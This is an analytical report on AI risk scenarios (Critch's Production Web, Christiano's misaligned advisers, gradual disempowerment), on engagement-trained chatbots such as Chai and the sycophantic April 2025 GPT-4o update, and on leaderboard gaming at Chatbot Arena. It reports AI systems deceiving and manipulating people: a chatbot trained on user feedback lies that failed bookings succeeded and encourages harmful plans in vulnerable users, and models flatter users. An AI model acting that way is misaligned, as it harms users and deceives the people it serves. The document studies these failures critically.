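Critch also described two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. Within one of them, a group that cares only about efficiency grows and makes that culture more productive, and the other culture copies it to keep up. Christiano asked why such a group would win against people who care about human flourishing but also invest their money, and he asked for a concrete example of American and Chinese manufacturers cooperating with each other better than their countries do. Critch suggested that two monopolies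 might agree to charge each other less, but he didn't convincingly explain why this would favour companies that had lost sight of human values, as Christiano had asked.

Carl Shulman doubted that governments would do nothing. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of a world economy of more than $130 trillion, and China produced over $14 trillion. He therefore thought a handful of governments could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would warn them that they were about to die. He also thought reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control until humanity went extinct this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. Both were personal estimates, and he gave no calculation for either.

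Christiano was clear that every machine in his story is misaligned. The adviser knows the client will object to the Ponzi scheme. The watchdogs could explain what is happening, but they frighten or reassure people on request instead. Training each machine properly would prevent the disaster, because it doesn't result from interactions among machines that are trying to help people.

Critch wrote that the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, and Christiano agreed that better coordination would help. Their practical disagreement was about what new researchers should work on. Because unreliable products don't sell, Critch expected companies to make their systems reliable without much outside help, but only reliable enough to protect each company's competitive position. He therefore wanted more people to work on cooperation between companies and countries. Christiano thought research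 on aligning individual systems would do more good.

### Two causes or one

Rohin Shah found both stories plausible and very similar. In his view, Critch presents the disaster mostly as a failure of coordination and Christiano as a failure of alignment, but neither story would be very plausible if either failure were absent or much less severe. He thought technical researchers would do slightly more good by working on alignment, but that a person's interest in the topic mattered more.

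Shah's view fits the details of both stories. With good coordination, Critch's boards could have kept their meetings, and Christiano's governments could have jointly stopped the factories while they still understood them. But in Christiano's story, coordination would mainly have given people more time, because it would not have taught anyone how to judge a factory design. Better alignment would have removed the need to coordinate.

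In 2022, members of DeepMind's safety team sorted ten accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe, grouping them by technical cause and by the path from that cause to disaster. The two causes are *specification gaming*, in which developers reward the wrong behaviour during training, and *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the rewards are right but the system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The path to disaster is either a system with bad goals seeking power or complicated interactions between systems that people depend on and can't easily stop.

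The team placed the Production Web and Part I of Christiano's 2019 post together, under specification gaming and interacting systems. The other eight accounts all involve a system that seeks power, as does the account the team found most plausible, which combines both technical causes.

The classification is less useful for deciding who should fix what. It counts feedback as good if it rewards exactly what a competent, well-motivated AI would do, so feedback is equally bad whether nobody could judge the system's work or the firm ignored people who could. The team also concentrated on risks with a mainly technical source and set aside those that come from poor decisions about how to use AI, so a firm that overrules its review panel would be hard to place. *cheat sheet of ai x risk*, a guide to the same accounts, argues that some of the technical causes need finer distinctions. Such categories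 seem fairly subjective in general, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025).

### A game between two developers

A small game illustrates what Critch means by a failure to cooperate. Two developers, A and B, sell competing chatbots. Each can train on engagement or on user welfare, as a good review panel would judge it. The table uses our own numbers to give their yearly profits, with A's first.

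| | B trains on welfare | B trains on engagement |
|---|---|---|
| **A trains on welfare** | 10, 10 | 4, 13 |
| **A trains on engagement** | 13, 4 | 7, 7 |

Whatever developer B does, developer A earns 3 more by switching to training on engagement. The same is true of B, so both switch and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each if neither had switched. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An honest AI adviser acting only in A's interest would recommend switching, so aligning each adviser with its owner doesn't solve the problem, though it could help if the advisers were good at negotiating a deal.

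Competition is the cause in this example, because a company that owned both chatbots would compare total profits of 20, 17 and 14 and train both on welfare. But if engagement brought in so much advertising that the developers earned 11 each when both switched to it, the single owner would choose engagement too, for a total of 22. Users would then get the same bad product with or without competition, and the developers would have no reason to agree to stop.

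Now go back to the original numbers and suppose that a share $s$ of users can see which chatbot serves them better. Let a developer that switches alone earn $13-5s$ and its rival earn $4+8s$, so that if every user can see quality, the honest developer earns 12 and the other 8. Switching pays against an honest rival if

$$13-5s>10, \quad\text{or}\quad s<0.6,$$

and it pays against a rival that has already switched if

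$$7>4+8s, \quad\text{or}\quad s<0.375.$$

Both developers switch to selling engagement if fewer than 37.5% of users can see quality, and neither does if more than 60% can. Between these values, the stable outcome is for one developer to sell engagement and the other to serve the users who can see quality. At 50%, for instance, the first earns 10.5 and the second earns 8, and neither gains by changing. A modest increase in the share of users who can see quality could therefore lead one developer to offer an honest product while the other still sells engagement.

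This works poorly for flattery, which users enjoy. It wouldn't help at all in the Production Web, where customers can see that the products are cheap and good. The harm there is a spillover from how the companies make them.

A penalty is simpler. Switching away from welfare always gains a developer 3, so any fine above 3 makes welfare the better choice for both developers, and neither has to pay it. If the regulator catches only one offence in four, the fine has to exceed 12. The regulator also has to find out how the developers train their chatbots and which versions they release. Christiano's 2021 story illustrates the risk of relying on penalties for what people can detect.

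The developers might manage without a regulator if they compete every year. Each could threaten to train on engagement permanently as soon as the other does. A developer that switches to engagement first would then gain 3 once and lose 3 in every later year, so switching isn't profitable if the developers value next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. This is close to Shulman's argument that a few large powers can reach a bargain. The arrangement depends on each developer being able to see what the other is doing, and it gets harder to maintain as more developers enter the market.

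### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument from companies to culture and government. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over all three even if AI capabilities never jumped suddenly and no AI system plotted to take over.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that economies and states need people's work, which Kulveit and colleagues think is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of American GDP for over a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70%, and most people have money to spend because someone needs their work.

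If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on close human oversight will lose to companies that don't. Young people will have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, which will make the economy even more dependent on AI. Workers will lose their wages and the power to strike.

Governments would change in a similar way. They have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. A government that is funded by taxes on AI companies and uses AI for its police and army needs much less from its citizens. States also compete, so one that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind. Cultural ideas that ruined a community have tended to die out with it, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas whatever happened to the people.

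People could stay rich but have less and less say in what happens, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In a more severe outcome, they couldn't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses would outbid them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would shift the problem to the state, because people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies would also use their growing wealth to lobby for rules that suited them, as tobacco companies did for decades.

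This partly answers Christiano's question about where an aligned company goes wrong. If a delivery company replaces 1,000 drivers with AI and passes the savings on to its shareholders, the AI works as its owners intended, but the drivers lose their wages and bargaining power. Christiano had asked about harm to shareholders, but most people have more to lose as workers and citizens. In 2021 he also said that aligning AI with its operators would not prevent every catastrophe, though he thought it would prevent the one in the Production Web.

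Like Christiano in 2019, Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to follow existing bad incentives more effectively. They mention A/B tests and recommendation algorithms, which have already made content more addictive.

The evidence that losing wages leads to losing political power is weaker. It comes mainly from governments that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens heavily. This suggests that established institutions can survive when a government becomes at least somewhat less dependent on the public. An economy in which hardly anyone's work was needed would be a much harder test. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of GDP that goes to AI and the share of major company decisions that AI makes, which would at least show whether the early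 steps were happening.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such accounts pay too little attention to how people would react. He credits Kulveit and colleagues with bringing society into a debate that had mostly been about technology, but says they still treat technology as the main force and leave out people's power to resist it. All the feedback in their account makes the danger worse, whereas real societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses change, such as protests, new political movements and open conflict.

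People also react to what they believe is happening, even when they are wrong. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. Similarly, people who expect very powerful AI could cause upheaval before anyone builds it. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

The criticism is only partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, including through strikes, boycotts and regulation. They expect resistance to fail because companies and states would have the means and the motive to overcome it. But they don't estimate how much resistance it would take to stop the process, so they haven't shown that people couldn't manage it. Jedlička doesn't settle this either. He expects conflict to make the future less predictable, and a conflict between states could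 also speed up the use of AI in war.

Critch's idea of a control loop helps show what kind of resistance might work. If drivers strike and force one delivery company to keep them, that company will probably lose business to companies that automate, and automation will continue. A law that covered every delivery company in the country would remove that disadvantage at home, though not against foreign rivals. Workers have the best chance of winning such a law while companies still need them.

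## Chatbots trained on user approval and return visits, 2023 to 2026

Christiano and Critch wrote about economies that don't exist yet, but chatbot companies have already made a smaller change that is easier to study. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the judgements of 40 contractors. By 2025 it was also training ChatGPT on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and choosing between versions partly by how often they returned.

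### Why companies turned to their users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists three attractions of training on users' feedback. The feedback is free, so a company can keep training without paying for labels. Satisfied users also use the product more, which benefits the company commercially. Finally, feedback from individuals lets the company adapt the chatbot to each person's taste.

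Contractors compare two answers to the same prompt, as the Bradley–Terry formula requires. Users usually see one answer and press one button or none, which makes their feedback less convenient for training. Newer training methods can use these single ratings directly, and companies can also ask users for comparisons. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes how OpenAI showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices.

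Users know what they wanted from an answer, while a contractor rating the answer can only guess. But a contractor can have instructions and time to check the facts, whereas a user who presses thumbs-up after reading a glowing review of a business plan usually hasn't checked any of it.

### Chai's companion chatbots

A company can also treat a user's next message as approval instead of collecting ratings. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues did this at Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, and described it in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). They considered contractors too slow and expensive, and doubted that contractors could judge how engaging a reply was.

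They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which they had trained further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. They then trained a small reward model on millions of replies from the app. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user kept talking, and in another, if the user didn't press the button to get a different reply. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted reward.

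Irvine and colleagues gave each of these versions to a separate group of new users and compared it over 30 days with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

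These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would have raised this to 13. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 percentage points, so the last two could differ by chance.

The version that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing people back. Avoiding replies people disliked worked better, which gives some support to the companies' argument that users return to a product because it is good. But Irvine and colleagues measured only use and ratings, so their results can't show whether the people who stayed were better off.

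The app also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. About 84% of the ratings were four stars, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. A company that wants longer conversations therefore has little reason to collect ratings from users if it can track their behavior. It also benefits from having many users, because ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times as large added 5 points.

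Chai can reasonably reply that it sells entertainment, and that people who open a thriller want to keep reading. This defence works better for a chatbot playing a pirate than for one playing a mentor, because users may follow the mentor's advice.

### Manipulating 2% of users

Williams and colleagues studied what a chatbot might learn if a company trained it on feedback from users whose approval is easy to win. Other AI models played the users, because testing on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already received safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all of the test situations.

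Its behaviour got worse within a few rounds of training. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or become violent. When people asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, it left out the drawbacks. It agreed with extreme political opinions. When it tried to book travel, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

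At first every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic for the therapy conversations, so the researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users open to manipulation. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details about their lives and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Our own numbers show why training favours this. Suppose that good advice wins approval from 80% of ordinary users and 40% of vulnerable ones, while harmful encouragement wins approval from 5% and 90%. With 2% of users vulnerable, the average approval is:

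| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 6.7% |
| Gives everyone good advice | 79.2% |
| Gives good advice, but encourages vulnerable users | 80.2% |

In a large A/B test, the last chatbot would appear to be an improvement of one percentage point. A chatbot trained on contractors' ratings usually has no information about the contractor, so it can't single out vulnerable contractors and gets its highest ratings by giving good advice.

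Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the change, and Williams and colleagues found no difference in scores when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. They also used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking people out of their trips, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

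A developer could have caught the false bookings by checking the tool's error messages, and the worst therapy advice by reading the conversations. The subtler failures that replaced them would have been harder to catch. The experiments used short conversations and small models, although larger ones with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. They can't show how often commercial chatbots do this to real people.

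### GPT-4o in April 2025

Five months after that study appeared, OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and soon had to withdraw it. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

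In early 2023, Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, began tracking how often people used it. Some colleagues objected, since OpenAI had until then focused mostly on impressive research. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure.

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and ran A/B tests with users on a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH won. Users preferred its answers, and four employees told the reporters that people were also more likely to come back to it daily.

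Among other changes from earlier versions, HH used memory and more recent data. OpenAI had also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these changes, which had looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is

$$R=(1-w)\,r_{\text{main}}+w\,r_{\text{thumbs}},$$

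where $w$ is the weight on users' ratings. If flattery lowers the main score by 1 point and raises the thumbs score by 3, it changes the total by

$$3w-(1-w)=4w-1.$$

At a weight of 20%, flattery loses 0.2 points, so training discourages it, but at 30% it gains 0.2 points and training encourages it. OpenAI's accounts don't include the real weights, but employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

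Accounts differ on how clearly Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, warned against HH before the launch. OpenAI says the testers worried more about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during these tests. Three employees say the team set up a channel on the company's messaging system specifically to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that it called them geniuses. When one asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night the company changed the chatbot's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

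That version, called GG, was one of "the last couple of" updates that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The company kept it because going further back would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. So some of the flattery stayed in ChatGPT to keep the product more capable, rather than to increase engagement.

### The changes OpenAI promised

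OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between personalities. Long-term satisfaction is a better goal than a thumbs-up, but flattery can also keep users satisfied for a long time.

In its second account, from 2 May, the company promised to change how it approves launches. Problems with behaviour could stop a launch even if the A/B tests looked good. The company would also add sycophancy tests to its release process, consider trying some versions on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates. The power to stop a launch matters most, because the company had launched HH even though the April testers had noticed something wrong.

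In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less flattering model. Many users found GPT-5 cold and protested so strongly that the company quickly gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026. OpenAI's stated reason was falling use, but The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that staff had also found the model's potential for harm hard to contain. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose it each day, or about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate. OpenAI retired a model that some people loved, so user demand didn't decide everything, but so few people still used it that the company stood to lose little business.

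Some of these users had strong reasons for their attachment, including one man who said GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI faces at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends. Such cases can reveal serious dangers, but they don't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

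### How much of this was competition?

The GPT-4o episode is the best-documented case of a chatbot company choosing a flattering version of its model, so the three questions from the background section are worth asking about it.

Some of the feedback OpenAI needed was available. The company had no release test for sycophancy, though one was technically possible, since its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and its testers had noticed a problem and, if the employees' account is right, identified it as sycophancy. The company knew less about the most serious harms because it wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

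OpenAI admits that it used other signals instead. It trained on thumbs ratings and launched HH because of how users in the test responded, much as Facebook judged its "bad for the world" model by how often people opened the app. OpenAI's accounts mention "usage patterns" only in general terms. The claim that users were more likely to return daily with HH comes from the four employees.

The evidence that competition played a role is weaker for April. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a rival, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that anyone moved the launch forward because of a rival. They describe heavy pressure to justify the company's valuation and attract investors, but a company without rivals could also face that pressure.

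The evidence is stronger for October 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley declared a "Code Orange" that month and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The Decoder mentions the Code Orange right after the April warning, but HH had launched six months before the Code Orange, so the Code Orange can't explain that launch.

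The October message shows that the head of ChatGPT saw users' reaction to a safer model as a competitive problem, but not that OpenAI weakened a safeguard in response. In the same month, Altman announced that ChatGPT could act more like a friend again and that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with it. He said the company had dealt with the serious mental health problems. Competition is a plausible motive for this decision, but so are users' complaints since August. OpenAI could also meet a daily-user target by making ChatGPT more useful.

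### Advice that people like too much

OpenAI's A/B test showed that users came back to HH, but not how its flattery affected them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of flattery on people who asked for advice about quarrels.

The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human figure is 0% only because the posts were selected by the forum's verdict, and individual readers would sometimes have disagreed with it.

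The models also endorsed statements about things like lying or forging a signature in 47% of the answers that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave a clear verdict on about 1,430 of the 6,560 statements, so it openly endorsed roughly a tenth of the whole set, which is still a lot.

The experiments with people provide better evidence of harm. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans discussed a real past conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. They were randomly assigned either a sycophantic version, which approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models did, or one that didn't flatter them. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

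In the preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people also rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that chose between the two versions by ratings or intended return visits would release the sycophantic one, which made people less willing to mend a quarrel. Some of the harm would fall on the other person in the quarrel, who never used the chatbot. The sycophantic version was also less likely to mention that person's point of view.

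The live experiment deliberately used ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. This is less of a concern in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where a crowd had judged them to be wrong, and the effects there were larger. All three experiments measured what people said they would do, whereas the A/B tests at Chai and OpenAI recorded whether users came back.

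Cheng and colleagues also varied the chatbot's tone in one experiment. They found that a warm, human style made no clear difference to people's judgement of the dispute, which was harmed by the chatbot's agreement with them. A developer might therefore be able to make a chatbot friendly without making it agree, which could satisfy some of the people who found GPT-5 cold.

### Other reasons why chatbots flatter

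The AI specialist Enrique Cortés-Rello told Expansión in *¿La IA te dice lo que quieres oír?* (2026) that there was no evidence that companies had designed their models to hook people. He blamed the models' training text, which reflects how people like to please each other.

This is probably part of the explanation. Seven of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested are open, so people can run them on their own computers without the developer learning whether those users come back. Those models were sycophantic too. Williams and colleagues also thought it was unclear how much sycophancy comes from the original training text and how much from later training on feedback.

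A company that chooses the versions users like best can end up keeping flattery without intending to. The GPT-4o episode shows that later training can make flattery worse, since OpenAI attributed the problem to a change in rewards, not in the text the model was first trained on. An engineer who only wanted to use customers' complaints could have added the same reward.

### Are the models of 2026 less sycophantic?

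Cheng and colleagues tested models from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Most measurements of newer models compare OpenAI's newer products with GPT-4o, which was unusually prone to flattery.

OpenAI says GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends, citing the Wall Street Journal. Outside researchers have also found improvements. A study with researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce apparent delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

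OpenAI also tested its models in long simulated conversations about self-harm. Its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Even at 99%, a conversation with 50 responses would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one failure if failures were independent. Failures probably cluster, so fewer conversations would contain any, but some of those would contain several.

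The outside results are mostly about people in distress, so they are weaker evidence about users who want to hear that a business plan is good or that a quarrel was someone else's fault. However, OpenAI's newest evaluation covers some everyday conversations about relationships and stress.

Ordinary users find it hard to test a chatbot for flattery. For TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless*, published in September 2026, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and more connected, and it agreed in part. In a new conversation, she said that social media had made people lonelier, and it answered, "Broadly, yes." She took this as a slight shift towards the opinion she had stated. But someone who thinks social media does more harm than good could honestly give both answers. A tester needs to ask many questions and have some idea of how the model answers when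 the user has expressed no view to distinguish flattery from a consistent opinion.

### Advertising, subscriptions and companions

OpenAI earned money mostly from subscriptions during this period, but in January 2026 it announced that it would also test advertising in ChatGPT. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the advertising, along with a subscription for $8 a month, as part of making AI available to more people. Storyboard18 reports that Altman, who had once called advertising a "last resort", attributed the change to the cost of running AI and the need to serve people who don't want to pay.

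Advertising changes how much an extra message is worth. Suppose that answering a message costs half a cent, advertisers pay an average of 0.8 cents for each message, and a subscription costs $20 a month. If a user goes from 300 to 600 messages a month, the monthly profit changes as follows:

| User | 300 messages | 600 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sees advertising | $0.90 | $1.80 |
| Pays $20 a month | $18.50 | $17.00 |

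A company funded by advertising earns more when users chat more, while one that charges a flat subscription loses money on the extra use. But habits also affect whether people renew. If heavier use raises the monthly renewal rate from 90% to 95%, the average subscriber stays for 20 months instead of 10, and the total profit per subscriber rises from $185 to $340. A subscription therefore removes the direct reward for long conversations, but the company can still profit from people depending on the product.

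OpenAI has promised that advertising won't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it will put long-term value to users ahead of short-term revenue. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines advertising plans for ChatGPT access* adds that early tests would exclude users under 18 and topics such as health, mental wellbeing and politics. Keeping advertisers out of the answers protects users from hidden product placement, and the exclusions would prevent OpenAI from earning advertising income directly from some of the most worrying conversations. These promises don't remove the incentive to make people use ChatGPT more, since a chatbot can still flatter people into coming back even if advertisers have no influence on its answers.

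Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, published a few weeks later, promised that its chatbot Claude would carry no advertising and said the company wanted Claude to act unambiguously in users' interests. Slashdot's *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free* reports that Anthropic rejected advertising partly because it would reward engagement over usefulness, and that the company earns its revenue from business contracts and paid subscriptions. Business customers can often check whether the work gets done, which makes flattery less profitable. Anthropic still gains when subscribers stay, so refusing ads reduces its incentive to seek engagement but doesn't remove it.

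Anthropic also advertised this difference during the Super Bowl. Altman called the company "dishonest" and said it sold an expensive product to rich people while OpenAI offered free access, AIChief reports. He has a point about access, because people who can't pay may be better off with a chatbot that shows ads than with none. Competition gave Anthropic a reason to promise a better incentive, which can help users if enough of them care about the promise and the company keeps it.

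Companion apps have the strongest reason to encourage attachment, because the relationship is what they sell. Irvine and colleagues openly say that social chatbots should be optimised for engagement and entertainment, and that the overall goal of commercial companies is retention. The companion app Replika began charging for erotic messages during the pandemic. Distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression and anxiety. Gretchen Krueger was then working on policy at OpenAI, which supplied Replika's technology. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky and that some of the harm had been foreseen.

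OpenAI describes its aim for general chatbots as "healthy engagement". But in its research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely or unhappy people use it more, but a company that measured success by daily visits would still count these users as its greatest successes.

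Outsiders can see where advertisements appear and can test a chatbot's answers, as Cheng and colleagues did, but they can't see how a company weights the chatbot's rewards, the results of its A/B tests or the warnings that its managers overruled. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that its advertising trial had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", which it had calculated itself, and in May it announced plans to extend the trial to five more countries. Anthropic's promise is easier to check because users would notice an advertisement, but they would not notice if the company started choosing versions of Claude by how often people came back. The public would not know that HH won on daily returns if four OpenAI employees had not told reporters.

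## Public rankings and automatic checks as training targets, 2024 to 2026

Buyers and investors can't see a company's internal tests, so many of them compare models by public scores, which gives developers a reason to focus on raising those scores. Developers also have to grade huge numbers of attempts during training, and the cheapest way is to set tasks that a program can check. A model can do well on a ranking or an automatic check without meeting a buyer's needs.

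### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a score

Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena, runs the best-known ranking of chatbots. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting, so brand names don't influence the vote.

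A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain, the site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that turns contractors' rankings into rewards, with whole chatbots in place of single answers. On the site's scale, which comes from chess, a model with score $s_A$ beats one with score $s_B$ with probability

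$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(s_B-s_A)/400}}.$$

A model that leads another by 100 points wins 64% of their matchups. The site's software finds the scores that best fit all the votes, so it can compare two models that have never been matched directly, as long as matchups with other models connect them.

The scores at the top are very close. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, lists the overall ranking for 12 to 18 October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 1,525 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 1,507. Under the rating formula, Gemini would be expected to win 52.6% of contests between the two. The next eight models were all within 13 points of second place.

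First place in a ranking can depend on very few votes. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed the leader by removing two particular votes from an older set of 57,477. The old and new leaders were both versions of GPT-4, so a buyer would have lost little by choosing either, but a company can advertise only one of them as the best.

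### Publishing the best of several scores

Singh and colleagues studied about two million contests from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the site let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in early 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the site, and they disclosed this interest.

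The following example, with our own numbers, shows how the practice inflates a score. Suppose that a developer's versions all have a true score of 1,300, and that the limited number of votes gives each measured score a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer that tests one version can expect to see 1,300. A developer that tests ten and publishes the highest score can expect about 1,315, although none of the versions is better than the others. If the versions also differ in true score, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the published gain is partly real:

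| Versions tested | Identical versions: gain from luck | Different versions: gain from luck | Different versions: real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 15 | 9 | 19 |
| 27 | 20 | 11 | 25 |

Scoring the winner again on fresh votes alone would remove the luck, on average, and leave the real gain.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site by submitting the same model twice. It scored 1,052 under one name and 1,069 under the other, and four other models scored in between. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that such a difference was within the expected margin of error. That is right, since each score had a margin of about 20 points, but a developer that can choose the higher of two such scores still gains from the error.

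The two sides disagree much more about the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for its simulation, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that these numbers come from a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated that the real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

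The margins of error in the October 2026 ranking support LMArena's estimate. A model with about 4,100 votes had a margin of 9 points. That implies a margin of roughly 10.5 points for 3,000 votes, and a gain of about 12 points from publishing the best of 50 identical versions. Twelve points is a tiny difference in quality, but 11 extra points would have lifted that week's ninth-placed model to third.

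LMArena also denied favouring anyone. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit several versions, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Under a policy dated September 2025, LMArena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. This should remove most of the effect of luck on the score.

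LMArena considers the remaining, real gain a good thing because a benchmark should help companies find their best models. Its rankings do this if voters prefer the answers that serve users best. But voters, like the ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up, often haven't checked the answers they praise. A company that picks the winner among 27 versions therefore selects for whatever impresses people in a short conversation.

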